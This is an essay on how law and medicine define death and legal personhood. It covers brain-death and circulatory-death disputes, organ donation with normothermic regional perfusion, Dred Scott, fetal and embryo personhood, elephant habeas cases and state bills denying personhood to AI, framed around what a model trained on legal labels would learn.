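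In 2015, the Nevada Supreme Court questioned whether the medical criteria used to diagnose brain death met the legal definition of death. Doctors in Reno had found that Aden Hailu, a university student, met the American Academy of Neurology's criteria, although earlier EEGs had shown electrical activity in her brain. Her father objected. The justices sent the case back to a lower court because the hospital had not shown that these criteria were the nationally accepted standard, or that they tested for the loss of all brain functions. Hailu's heart stopped before the lower court ruled. In 2017, Nevada's legislators named the academy's guidelines in the state's statute, which settled whose standard applies there.

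A developer who uses the statute's text to teach a model the legal meaning of "dead" would face the same conflict. Under a literal reading, some patients whom hospitals routinely declare dead would still be alive, and the developer would have to decide whether those declarations are errors or the best evidence of what the law means.

### The higher-brain view and Terri Schiavo

Some philosophers think the whole-brain standard requires too much. Robert Veatch argued from the 1970s onward that a human being dies when the capacity for consciousness is permanently lost, even if the brainstem still works. A common argument for this view uses a thought experiment in which surgeons move your brain into another body and your old body keeps breathing. Most people judge that you have gone with the brain. If so, you were never identical with the living organism left behind, and its breathing doesn't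 show that you still exist. In Jeff McMahan's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as one of the main options, each of us is an "embodied mind", meaning the part of a brain that can support a stream of consciousness.

Opponents can accept the thought experiment and still reject the conclusion. The thought experiment concerns when a *person* ceases to exist, and a body that breathes, sleeps and wakes seems alive in the way a dog is. Defenders of the higher-brain view then have to say either that the person and the organism die at different times, or that the organism's death isn't the one that matters. Almost everyone would find it intolerable to bury or cremate a breathing body, so even under a higher-brain law someone would first have to stop the breathing.

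It is also hard to tell whether a patient has lost consciousness. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis, and a scanner showed brain activity like that of healthy volunteers given the same instruction. Yelena Bodien and colleagues (2024) tested 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands and found that 60 of them, about a quarter, responded to instructions in their brain activity. These findings show that a higher-brain rule based on the usual bedside examination would have mislabeled some conscious people as dead. They don't refute the higher-brain concept itself, because it also counts a patient with hidden awareness as alive.

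The courts decided Terri Schiavo's case on what she would have wanted, although it is often treated as a test of that concept. She collapsed in Florida in 1990, aged 26, after her heart stopped, and doctors later diagnosed a vegetative state. In 1998 her husband, Michael, asked a court to let her feeding tube be withdrawn, and her parents opposed him. In 2000 the judge found clear and convincing evidence that she would not have wanted to continue. Florida's legislature then passed a law that let the governor have the tube put back, but the state's supreme court struck it down. Congress sent the dispute to the federal courts, which declined to intervene. She died on March 31, 2005, thirteen days after doctors removed the tube for the last time. The autopsy found that her brain weighed about half of what would be expected.

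American law lets patients refuse treatment, including artificial feeding, and lets others carry out that refusal when the patient can no longer speak. Terri Schiavo's life support could therefore be withdrawn without declaring her dead. Yudkowsky had used her case to show that whether ending life support is murder depends on a contested boundary. Florida's courts decided the case by asking what she had wanted, so they didn't need to change the definition of death or rule on whether she was still a person. This weakens one argument for a higher-brain definition of death, namely that families need it in order to stop treatment. It doesn't settle the matter for organ donation, because the dead donor rule allows vital organs to be taken only from patients who are already dead.

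The inscription Michael Schiavo chose for his wife Terri's grave gives February 25, 1990, as the day she "departed this earth" and March 31, 2005, as the day she was "at peace", but the state recorded only the second as the date of her death.

### Jahi McMath's two deaths

Jahi McMath, 13, had surgery for sleep apnea in Oakland, California, on December 9, 2013. She bled heavily, and her heart stopped. Three days later, doctors declared her brain-dead. Her mother, Nailah Winkfield, refused to accept the diagnosis because Jahi's body was warm and her heart was beating. A judge appointed an outside neurologist from Stanford, who confirmed the diagnosis, and the county issued a death certificate. Under a settlement with the hospital, Winkfield took her daughter away in January 2014 and flew her to New Jersey, where the law allowed doctors to keep treating her as a living patient.

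Her body kept functioning for four and a half more years. She went through puberty, which depends on signals from the hypothalamus. A brain scan in 2014 showed that much of the brain's structure had survived, although tissue normally breaks down after total loss of blood flow. Shewmon studied videos her family had recorded and concluded that she sometimes moved a hand or a finger when her mother asked. He thought she had met the accepted criteria for brain death in 2013 but had later been minimally conscious, at least some of the time.

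If Shewmon was right, the official tests were used correctly and still produced the wrong label. He suggested that blood flow to her brain had fallen low enough to suppress its activity without destroying it. Skeptics answered that the spinal cord can produce movements on its own, and that relatives' videos can't replace a full repeat examination with a breathing test. The scan and the puberty are harder to explain away than the videos, but the surviving tissue and hormones they show don't prove awareness.

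Whether the girl was alive affected the damages in her family's malpractice suit, because only a living child could claim the cost of lifelong care. In 2017 a California judge allowed the family to argue before a jury that she was alive. She died of internal bleeding and liver failure in June 2018, before a trial could settle the question, and New Jersey issued a second death certificate.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case highlights a conflict between medicine's authority to determine death and the public's willingness to accept its verdict. The case also blurs the difference between factual error and disagreement about values. No scan could have refuted Winkfield's belief that her daughter's heartbeat meant she was alive, but a better examination might have refuted Shewmon's belief that the girl had shown signs of consciousness.

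### Letting people choose

A 1991 New Jersey law bars doctors from declaring death by the brain standard if they have reason to believe that doing so would violate the patient's religious beliefs. They must wait until circulation and breathing have stopped, and insurers may not refuse to pay for care because of those beliefs. The state wrote the exemption largely for Orthodox Jews, some of whom hold, as Rabbi Bleich had told the President's Commission, that death comes only when circulation and breathing end. New York asks hospitals for a weaker "reasonable accommodation" of religious or moral objections, which can mean extra time on the ventilator after the declaration. California requires hospitals to give families a reasonably brief period to gather at the bedside.

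Japan took the opposite approach and at first required patients to opt in to being declared dead by brain criteria. The surgeon Juro Wada performed the country's first heart transplant in 1968, and suspicion that the donor had not been dead led to a criminal investigation. Prosecutors brought no charges, but the affair helped delay legislation for nearly thirty years. A law passed in 1997 let doctors treat brain death as death for transplantation only if the patient had agreed in writing both to donate and to have death determined that way, and the family did not object. Two patients with the same injury could therefore have a different legal status because one had filled in a donor card. A revision that took effect in 2010 let families consent when the patient had not refused, and opened donation to children under 15.

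Veatch, the best-known advocate of choice, thought that people should be able to pick from a few reasonable definitions of death, with a default for those who said nothing. The case for this is strongest if the dispute is about values, since doctors have no special authority over those. New Jersey's exemption, in force for 35 years, also offers some practical evidence, since the confusion over inheritance, marriage and insurance that the Commission feared has not been its most visible result.

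People who think death is a biological fact object that choosing a definition makes no more sense than choosing one's date of birth. Others accept that values are involved but object to the consequences of allowing a choice. A hospital may have to keep a brain-dead patient in an intensive-care bed that someone else needs. A religious exemption leaves out a secular person who has the same doubts about brain death, and a purely individual right is hard to apply to a child like McMath, whose mother's convictions stood in for her own. Whether an assailant is guilty of homicide could also depend on the victim's beliefs, though this problem is smaller than it looks because prosecutors already deal with victims who die long after an attack.

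The risks also depend on which standard a person chooses. Choosing the circulatory standard gives that person more protection but burdens others. A person who chose a higher-brain standard would give up protection while still breathing, and a mistaken diagnosis could not be undone once surgeons had removed the heart. A state could reasonably allow the first choice and forbid the second, as New Jersey's law in effect does.

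Under Japan's rule, the label "dead" depended partly on a decision to donate organs. This is a problem for a model meant to learn what death is, and it supports the view that people draw the line between life and death with a purpose in mind.

### "Irreversible" and "permanent"

Most people die when their hearts stop, and for them the brain standard hardly matters. But the word "irreversible" in the UDDA's circulatory branch became contentious when surgeons began taking organs from patients who had died this way. Usually, doctors and family first agree to withdraw life support. If the patient's pulse then stops, the doctors wait, usually for five minutes, before declaring death, and surgeons then remove the organs. In 2025, about 8,000 donors in the United States died by the circulatory standard. They made up 49.2 percent of all deceased donors with recovered organs, up from 36.1 percent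 in 2023, according to *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP)*, a page from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the transplant system.

Once the heart has been stopped for five minutes, it is very unlikely to restart on its own. Sonny Dhanani and colleagues (2021) monitored patients after doctors had withdrawn life support and found that heart activity sometimes returned briefly, but never after a pause longer than four minutes and twenty seconds. A team with the right equipment could still often restore circulation after five minutes, as such teams do in other patients.

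Whether a loss of circulation is irreversible depends on what it means to say that it "cannot" be reversed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient in cardiac arrest whom a bypass machine could revive. If the hospital has no such machine, doctors can't reverse the arrest in practice. If it has one but the patient has refused resuscitation, they can't reverse it ethically. In the strictest sense, the loss is irreversible only if no intervention could revive the patient. Supporters of the "permanence principle" think this standard is too strict. They require only that circulation won't return by itself and that nobody will try to restore it.

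Critics object that this makes death depend on other people's plans. Suppose two patients' hearts stopped five minutes ago and their bodies are in the same condition, but only one has refused resuscitation. If that patient is dead, the critics say, then so is the other, even though a medical team may be about to save him. They accuse supporters of confusing when it is acceptable to *declare* death with the conditions for *being* dead.

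The usual reply is that doctors have always worked this way. A physician who finds an elderly patient without a pulse doesn't wait until the heart would be impossible to restart, and nobody accuses her of declaring death too early. This is true but doesn't quite answer the critics, because the extra minutes make no practical difference in her patient's case, while a donor has a surgeon waiting. Some writers accept that donation may start before the donor's condition is irreversible in the strictest sense, but argue that the declaration is still justified because waiting longer would benefit nobody.

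Others question whether death happens at an exact moment. They compare dying to the passage from day to night, which has no single dividing instant, and conclude that society must choose a point. Opponents answer that although tissues decay gradually, the organism as a whole may still die at a definite time, even if doctors can identify it only afterward. In either case, the law requires a time for the death certificate.

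Heart transplants made the puzzle more vivid. In 2008 surgeons in Denver reported transplanting hearts from three infants whom doctors had declared dead after their circulation stopped. In two cases the doctors had waited only 75 seconds before declaring death. The hearts then beat in other children. Defenders pointed out that the act refers to circulation, so a heart restarting in the recipient doesn't show that the donor's circulation could have returned. Critics thought this reading fit the act's wording but not what people had meant by it.

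Permanence is difficult to teach from medical records alone. A monitor may show the same five minutes without a pulse in both of the critics' patients, though only one should be labeled "dead". The difference is a decision recorded on a form, or perhaps only made in conversation. A model without that information could not reproduce the labels, no matter how many monitor readings it had.

### The failed revision of the American law

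In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the US states, appointed a committee to revise the UDDA and address several of these disputes together. Proposals would have replaced "irreversible" with "permanent", and "all functions of the entire brain" with the signs that doctors actually test for. The committee also considered whether to let people refuse the brain standard and whether doctors should need consent for the tests.

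Each change would have brought the law closer to practice, but each drew objections. More than a hundred doctors and scholars signed a statement, organized by Shewmon, that supported revising the act but opposed the proposed wording because it would legalize a practice they thought didn't meet the existing standard. Transplant professionals worried that an opt-out would reduce donations and lead to long periods of futile treatment. Religious and disability groups feared weaker protection for patients with severe brain injuries. The commission couldn't find wording that enough people would support, so it paused the project in September 2023, and the 1981 text stayed in force.

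The coalition behind the original act had agreed on a result but not on the reasons for it. By 2023 such an agreement was no longer possible, because the questions under discussion were those the first one had left open. The neurologists' guideline appeared a few weeks after the pause, so American doctors updated the examination while legislators left the criterion unchanged.

Britain could change its definition more easily than the United States because no statute fixed the wording. In 2025 the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges issued a new code of practice that defines death as the permanent loss of the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe. Doctors can confirm death through circulatory or neurological tests, or from unmistakable bodily signs such as decomposition. The code uses the word "permanent", which the Americans could not agree on, and gives the circulatory and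 neurological standards a shared rationale centered on the brain. American critics of brain death would dispute much of the code, but its definition does match the tests British doctors use.

### Restarting circulation after death

Normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) is a way to keep a donor's organs from deteriorating after circulation stops. After the declaration of death, surgeons close off the blood vessels that lead to the brain and connect the body to a pump, which sends warm, oxygenated blood through the organs they hope to transplant. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, distinguishes two forms in *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025). The abdominal form sends blood to organs such as the liver and kidneys. The thoraco-abdominal form also sends blood to the heart and lungs,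 and the heart may beat again inside the donor's chest.

Supporters of the technique have a strong practical case. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, and about twelve die each day because of the shortage, according to NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026). The organizations that arrange donations say in AOPO's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026) that it makes more organs available and improves recipients' outcomes. They also stress that the patient's own medical team determines death, independently of the donation process.

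The objection follows from the argument for permanence. Doctors declare the donor dead on the understanding that nobody will restore circulation, but a surgical team then restores it. Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist at the University of Rochester, told NPR that this means "taking organs from people who are no longer dead." Smith (2026), in *New Rule Lets Doctors Cause Brain Death to Harvest Patients’ Organs*, an opinion piece for an anti-abortion news site, also argues that if restarting the heart makes the donor alive again, then blocking the arteries to the head kills the donor by causing brain death.

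Defenders answer that the pump restores blood flow only to a region of the body, not to the person. On this view, only the loss of circulation to the brain has to be permanent, and the closed vessels guarantee that it is. This reply is persuasive if a stopped heart matters only because the brain will stop too, but it fits the UDDA less well, because the act's circulatory branch doesn't mention the brain. Defenders could instead argue under the act's other branch that the donor is now brain-dead, but nobody has carried out the examination normally required to establish that.

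Smith's second charge depends on the brain's condition when the surgeons close the vessels. HRSA acknowledges that brain function may vary from patient to patient when doctors declare circulatory death, and relies on the waiting period and the blocked vessels to ensure that any function has stopped before organ recovery. Closing an artery can't kill a donor who is already dead at five minutes. If the donor is not yet dead, the defender can still say that no blood was reaching the brain anyway and that the clamp only keeps it from returning. But the surgeons' pump created the possibility of revival that the clamp then removes. Smith's first charge is weaker against the abdominal form, because that form doesn't restart the heart.

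Regulators became involved after safety reports. In September 2024 HRSA received a letter alleging risks to patients and breaches of policy. On March 5, 2025, HRSA (2025) gave OPTN until April 30 to submit a plan for national standards and asked for records of circulatory-death donation cases since 2021. Its staff had already found large differences among local protocols. Six allowed or mentioned placing tubes in a patient's blood vessels before death to prepare for the pump, one prohibited it, and 23 did not address it. Only two of the six specified that staff should remove the tubes if the patient didn't die in time to donate.

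In a second directive, dated September 26, 2025, HRSA (2025) told OPTN to form a working group, educate its members and start with the most urgent data. The agency had learned that 29 procurement organizations were using 11 outside companies to support the procedure, and that only two of them were business members of OPTN. Two months later, OPTN issued its safety notice. OPTN had verified reports of blood returning to donors' brains, which it called "extremely rare" and attributed to slipped clamps, unusual anatomy or unnoticed alternative routes for the blood. Because clamping alone was not enough, OPTN advised surgeons to also cut the vessels above the blockage, so that any blood heading for the brain would drain away.

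OPTN's president tightened this advice in May 2026, in a message that the American Society of Transplant Surgeons reposted as Magee (2026), *A Message to the OPTN Community Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*. The version on HRSA's site, OPTN's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, tells teams not to use paralyzing drugs, because an attempt to breathe could be the first sign that blood had reached the brain. If signs of life appear, the donor must immediately return to the original medical team's care. A person whom doctors have declared dead may therefore become a patient again, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the declaration recorded an irreversible condition.

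OPTN's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP) Workgroup* (2026) records that members had trouble deciding at their June meeting what would count as a sign of life. They disagreed about whether movements of the diaphragm show that blood has reached the brain or could be spinal reflexes, and several noted that published research doesn't fully resolve the question. They agreed that a procurement team should stop and let the patient's doctors reassess rather than judge this for itself. Members also doubted whether someone who ticks a box on a driver's license application has agreed to a procedure that risks returning blood to the brain. In July, a lawyer advised the group that the law did not require disclosure, but it decided to set minimum disclosures anyway (OPTN, *NRP Workgroup*, 2026).

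In February, the workgroup agreed to replace "cardiac death" with "circulatory death" throughout its draft, according to OPTN's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP) Workgroup* (2026). The older term fits poorly when the heart of the person declared dead will soon beat again.

OPTN's board approved the first phase of national rules on November 6, 2026, effective December 6. NPR reported that the rules call for surgeons both to clamp the vessels to the brain and to cut holes in them, and recommend against paralyzing drugs. OPTN had promised in its *Response to Questions from the Community* that a public comment period would come before any such policy reached the board, but the board adopted the first phase as an emergency measure before the public could comment. Claire Morgan, the transplant surgeon who first reported signs of life to HRSA, objected to this and doubted that the rules add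 much protection, since most surgeons already clamp the vessels and cut holes in them. Raymond Lynch, HRSA's director of transplantation, maintains that the technique is ethical and, "if it is done properly", safe.

The rules address the danger that a donor's brain might recover, which Morgan's reports made urgent, but Ross's objection would remain even if every clamp held. The board could require surgeons to cut an artery, but it could not change the state statutes that define death, and the attempt to revise those had stalled three years earlier.

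Hospital records will still list these donors as dead from the time of the first declaration. In the thoraco-abdominal form, later readings may show a beating heart and well-oxygenated blood, which in almost any other patient without a diagnosis of brain death would mean the patient was alive. A model could learn the exception if the record also showed the decision not to resuscitate, the time of the declaration and when surgeons cut the last vessel, which OPTN has asked procurement organizations to document. The model would then reproduce the transplant system's labels accurately, including those Ross considers false.

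## Who counts as a person in law

The President's Commission held that no one should be dead for one legal purpose and alive for another, but lawmakers have let the meaning of "person" vary by purpose. An American corporation is a person when it signs a contract but not when a court considers a petition for release from custody. A frozen embryo in Alabama is a child under one statute but is not covered by another. A model that copied only the labels from such records would miss most of what the courts and legislatures decided, because each decision served a particular purpose and gave a reason.

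### A ruling that later generations rejected

Dred Scott was an enslaved man whose owner had taken him to live in Illinois and the Wisconsin Territory, where slavery was illegal. He sued for his freedom, and in March 1857 the US Supreme Court ruled against him by 7 to 2. According to Oxford University Press's *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the Court held that Scott could not sue in federal court because he was not an American citizen. It also struck down the Missouri Compromise, by which Congress had kept slavery out of some territories, and held that the Fifth Amendment protected owners' property in slaves.

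Chief Justice Roger Taney did not deny that Scott was a person in the ordinary sense. In the Bill of Rights Institute's *Excerpts From Majority and Dissenting Opinions*, he asks whether a "class of persons" belonged to the American people, and answers that the Constitution did not include them among its "citizens". The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to deprive any "person" of life, liberty or property without due process. Taney applied it to the owner's property and not to Scott's liberty. Other laws treated enslaved people as persons when that served lawmakers. The Constitution counted three-fifths of them toward a state's seats in the House of Representatives, and slave states put them on trial for crimes. James Madison wrote in *Federalist* No. 54 (1788) that the law regarded them as persons in some respects and property in others.

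In *Scott v. Sanford*, Taney presented his decision as a report of whom earlier Americans had counted as part of the people. He relied on "the legislation and histories of the times" to conclude that the founders had not included Black people, enslaved or free. The two dissenters thought he had misread the record. John McLean, quoted in House Divided's *Dred Scott Case (1857)*, pointed out that several states, including some slave states, had recognized people of color as citizens by letting them vote. Teaching American History's summary of the dissenters' evidence includes five states that allowed African Americans to vote in the founding period. Taney's opinion was therefore unreliable even as a description of past practice.

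A civil war and two constitutional amendments undid the Dred Scott ruling. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. The Fourteenth, in 1868, made nearly everyone born in the United States a citizen and barred states from denying "any person" the equal protection of the laws. No new facts about Scott had emerged between the ruling and the amendments. Americans now regard the decision as already wrong when the Court issued it, not merely as out of date.

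If a developer in 1857 could have trained a model on every American statute and judgment about enslaved people, the model would have learned that courts enforced contracts to sell them, tried them for murder and usually rejected their claims to rights. It would have scored well on held-out test cases and might well have predicted the result in Scott's case. The records of slavery contained thousands of cases of the kind in question, with fairly consistent labels, but the labels were unjust. Pre-ventilator hospital records failed for a different reason, which was that they contained no patients like Adriana Smith.

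Concept drift describes the change between 1857 and 1868, but not the judgment that the old labels were mistaken. Retraining on recent labels gives the right answer about Scott now, but it would have given the wrong one in 1857, and it can't identify which of today's labels people will later reject.

A developer could still have done better than using the majority label, which would have treated a 7 to 2 vote as certain. A model trained on the full split would have assigned the dissenting view a probability of 22 percent. Recording who supplied the labels would have shown that enslaved people had almost no part in it. The written record also included abolitionists' arguments, and it showed that the legal system punished enslaved people as responsible adults but sold them as goods. A model that could weigh reasons might have detected this conflict. Consistency alone would not have determined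 how to resolve it, since a legislature could also have made the law consistent by removing the few protections enslaved people had.

Later courts also had to choose between past usage and present judgment. In 1879 soldiers arrested Standing Bear, a Ponca chief, for leaving his reservation. He sought habeas corpus, a court order that makes a jailer justify holding someone. The US government argued that a Native American was not a "person" who could ask for it. Judge Elmer Dundy consulted a dictionary, found that the word covered any member of the human race, and ordered Standing Bear's release. In 1928 the Supreme Court of Canada held that women were not "qualified persons" who could sit in the Senate, because the constitution's drafters in 1867 had not meant to include them. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, reversed the decision a year later. The Canadian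 judges may have been right about what people meant in 1867, but the Privy Council thought the customs of that time should not decide the question.

### Before birth

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), Texas argued that a fetus is a "person" under the Fourteenth Amendment. The US Supreme Court accepted that, if so, the case for a right to abortion would fail, because the amendment would protect the fetus's life. But it concluded that the word "does not include the unborn", as quoted by Legal Voice (2024), a women's rights organization. The Court relied mainly on the Constitution's text, where almost every other use of "person", such as in the age requirements for members of Congress, makes sense only for someone already born. It ruled only on the word's meaning in the Constitution and declined to decide when life begins.

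*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) ended the constitutional right to abortion without replacing that interpretation. The majority held that the Constitution does not protect abortion because the right is not deeply rooted in American history. It also said that its opinion was not based on any view about whether or when a fetus has the rights that people have after birth. The ruling left states free to draw their own lines.

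Opponents of abortion had first tried to change the Constitution, as the Fourteenth Amendment's supporters had done after Dred Scott. Legal Voice's *Fetal Personhood Law In the United States* counts more than 300 such federal proposals since 1973. Only one reached a floor vote, and the Senate rejected it in 1983. The movement then turned to state laws on particular subjects, where courts had already been deciding law by law whether a fetus was covered. In 1969 a New York court had held that a stillborn fetus was not a "decedent" under the state's wrongful death statute. In 1970 California's supreme court held that a fetus was not a "human being" under the state's murder law. California's legislators responded without deciding whether a fetus was a human being. They made it murder to kill "a human being, or a fetus", with an exception for abortion.

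The Alabama case began in 2020, when a hospital patient wandered into a fertility clinic's storage area in Mobile and dropped several frozen embryos on the floor. The embryos' parents sued under the state's Wrongful Death of a Minor Act. The law firm Epstein Becker Green dates the act to 1872, long before doctors could create embryos outside the body through in vitro fertilization (IVF). In February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that the parents could sue. In *LePage v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C.* (Mitchell, 2024), the majority relied on the court's earlier holdings that unborn children are "children" under the act, and found no exception for those outside the womb. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, reports that the court also reasoned that any ambiguity should favor the embryos because of a state constitutional amendment on the sanctity of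 unborn life.

The clinic's lawyers warned that the ruling would make IVF more expensive and storage impractical. The judges answered that such concerns were for the legislature, according to the Professional Negligence Law Reporter. The lawyers also argued that the civil act should have the same scope as Alabama's homicide law, which covers an unborn child only "in utero", but the majority disagreed. A frozen embryo in Alabama is therefore a child under the civil act, and its parents can seek punitive damages if it is destroyed, although destroying it is not homicide.

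Several Alabama clinics stopped treating patients within days of the ruling. Less than three weeks after it, the governor signed a law that protects IVF providers and patients from lawsuits and prosecution over the damage or death of an embryo. The law does not state whether an embryo is a child, so it left the court's classification of embryos as children in place but removed most of its practical effect. A model that learned that classification would be badly wrong about how Alabama treats embryos in a clinic.

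The Federalist Society's *IVF and the Original Meaning of "Minor Child"* (2024) calls the Alabama ruling the first in the country to count frozen embryos as children under a wrongful death statute. Outside wrongful death law, a 1986 Louisiana statute had already gone further by making an embryo in a laboratory a "juridical person" and barring its intentional destruction. Reingold's *Fetal 'Personhood'* (2026) reports that since the Alabama ruling, many states have introduced bills to classify frozen embryos as children, while Congress has failed to pass a law protecting IVF.

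The number of states in which a fetus is a person depends on which laws one counts. As of September 2026, 17 states had fetal personhood laws that applied to criminal or civil matters, according to the National Partnership for Women & Families' *10 Things Everyone Needs To Know About Personhood Laws* (2026). Pregnancy Justice's *"Fetal Rights" Established by Law or Judicial Decision* counts at least 24 states whose abortion laws use phrases such as "unborn human being". Both groups campaign against these laws. The wording of the laws can affect when a parent may collect child support in Kentucky and whether someone faces a murder charge in Iowa, according to the ABA Journal.

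A Kentucky case from January 2026 shows how narrow such a law can be. Police arrested a woman for fetal homicide after she took abortion pills and buried the remains. News From The States reports that prosecutors dropped the charge because the state's fetal homicide laws cannot apply to a pregnant woman. The same fetus could have been a homicide victim if someone else had ended the pregnancy. A model trained only on the fetus's age and condition could not learn this rule, because whether the law treats the death as homicide depends on who is accused.

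Canada's rule is simpler. Its Criminal Code treats a child as a human being once it has completely left its mother's body alive. In 1989 Jean-Guy Tremblay obtained a court order to stop his former partner, Chantal Daigle, from having an abortion, partly on the ground that the fetus was a "human being" under Quebec's charter of rights. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected this argument, holding that science could not settle the matter because deciding whether a fetus is a person in law is a "fundamentally normative task". The rule has exceptions. For example, someone who injures a fetus commits homicide if the child is born alive and then dies of the injury. But legal status in Canada almost always depends on birth, and a model could easily learn that, even though Canadians disagree about whether birth is what matters morally. Legal Voice's *Fetal 'Personhood' on the Global Stage*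 (2026) describes the United States as an outlier and reports that international courts have rejected similar personhood claims.

### Corporations, a river and elephants

Corporations became legal persons because it was useful for a company to be able to own property, sign contracts and be a party to a lawsuit. Such a company can outlast its founders, and its creditors have someone to sue. Courts have extended some constitutional rights to companies, including free speech, and refused others, such as the right not to incriminate oneself. In 2011 the telephone company AT&T argued that because the federal freedom-of-information law defines "person" to include corporations, the law's protection of "personal privacy" must cover them too. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, noting that people do not ordinarily use "personal" to describe a company.

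New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 for different reasons. The local Māori tribes regard the river as an ancestor and had fought for control of it for more than a century. The act settled their claims against the state and recognizes the river, from the mountains to the sea, as a single living whole with the rights, duties and liabilities of a legal person. Two guardians speak for it, one chosen by the tribes and the other by the government. Existing private property rights continue. Parliament did not have to find that the river was conscious or could suffer. The status gave the tribes and the government a form of ownership they could accept without either conceding ownership to the other.

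Evidence about elephants' minds has had much less effect on judges. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American advocacy group, sought habeas corpus in New York's courts to free Happy, an elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. Its experts testified that elephants are self-aware, remember for decades, communicate intentionally and feel empathy. In June 2022 New York's highest court ruled 5 to 2 against the group. The majority called the evidence about elephants' intelligence essentially undisputed but irrelevant, since habeas corpus protects the liberty of humans "because they are humans" (DiFiore, 2022, *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*).

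DiFiore also reasoned that animals, unlike corporations, cannot take on legal duties. She added that the group wanted Happy moved to a sanctuary, not released, and New York grants the writ only to someone entitled to immediate release. The court also said that a ruling for Happy would threaten farming, medical research and pet ownership, and it saw no clear standard for deciding which species would qualify. The argument about duties is the weakest, because infants and people with severe dementia have rights without being able to carry out duties. The majority answered that humans as a species can accept duties, but this makes rights depend on species membership rather than on what the individual can do. The argument about standards is stronger, because Judge Rowan Wilson, in dissent, proposed weighing the value of the confinement to the animal and to society, and two judges could easily do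 that honestly and reach opposite results.

The dissenters also recalled that judges had once used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whose rights the law did not yet recognize. The majority called this an "odious comparison". Opponents of abortion make a similar argument when they compare *Roe* with *Dred Scott*. Past courts wrongly excluded some humans, which is a good reason for caution about any exclusion. But this history can't prove that embryos or elephants should count as persons, because anyone who wants to extend personhood can cite it.

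In January 2025, Colorado's supreme court reached the same result for five elderly elephants, on different grounds, in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society*. Colorado's habeas corpus statute covers "any person", and the state's general definition of that word includes corporations, trusts and government agencies. The justices nevertheless read the habeas statute as limited to human beings. They relied partly on dictionary definitions, as Dundy had when he ruled that Standing Bear was a person, and partly on the reasoning that legislators would have stated so great a change plainly.

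The trial judge in Colorado took as true, as the rules require at that stage of a case, the claim that elephants cannot function normally in a zoo. He also accepted that these five elephants would be better off in a sanctuary. Neither point changed the outcome, because the Colorado Supreme Court held that the statute excludes animals "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated they may be".

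Other American judges have agreed. Hawaii's appeals court rejected an elephant petition on January 28, 2026, according to the property-law blog inversecondemnation (2026). Keane (2026), in *Judge Again Rejects Elephant 'Personhood' Bid*, an article for a firearms trade group, reports that a Pennsylvania judge dismissed another petition, filed on behalf of five elephants at the Pittsburgh zoo. In 2016, however, an Argentine judge granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee named Cecilia, who then moved to a sanctuary in Brazil. A model trained only on American rulings would almost certainly predict the next elephant case correctly, but it would learn nothing about whether intelligence or suffering should matter, because the judges set those features aside.

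### Laws that deny personhood to AI

Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), and four states have enacted such bills.

| State | Status in late 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | No personhood for AI, animals, objects or features of the environment |
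| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Similar to Idaho's |
| Utah | Law since May 2024 | No government body may grant or recognize personhood in AI or ten other categories |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | "Person" in the state's code excludes AI, software, hardware and machines |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate | No personhood for AI, animals or objects |
| Ohio | Not enacted | Declares AI nonsentient and bars personhood |
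| Missouri | Not enacted | Declares AI nonsentient for all purposes under state law |
| Kentucky | Proposed in September | Confirms that AI is not a person or a shield from criminal liability |

The early laws were written to stop campaigners from winning legal rights for rivers and animals, and had little to do with AI. Debele's *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence* places Utah's bill in this effort. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) lists artificial intelligence alongside land, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Tennessee's law addresses AI more directly. It passed the House 93 to 2 and the Senate 26 to 6, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. The bill as introduced, which LegiPlex reproduces, also defined "life", partly as continual change "preceding death", and excluded AI from that definition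 as well.

Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), but the bill stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). It would not have changed the status of corporations or cities (BillTrack50). In Ohio, bills lapse if they do not pass by the end of December, and in November AI regulations seemed unlikely to pass by then (Trau, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026). Adrielle Camuel, who sponsored the Kentucky proposal, is a Democrat (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026), though Republicans have sponsored most of the others.

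Sponsors have given different reasons for the same label. Ohio's Thaddeus Claggett appealed to the religious doctrine that God made only humans in his image. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software, a practical worry that doesn't depend on what AI systems are like inside. Someone could share that worry and still think an AI might one day deserve moral concern.

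A legislature can settle by statute that an AI is not a legal person, but not that it lacks consciousness. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* and the bill before the Missouri House of Representatives would declare AI systems to be neither legal persons nor conscious. Ohio's provides that no AI system "shall be considered to possess consciousness". The Uniform Determination of Death Act's drafters had avoided the phrase "shall be considered", and Ohio's bill shows why, since its wording would apply to every future system, whatever researchers found out about it.

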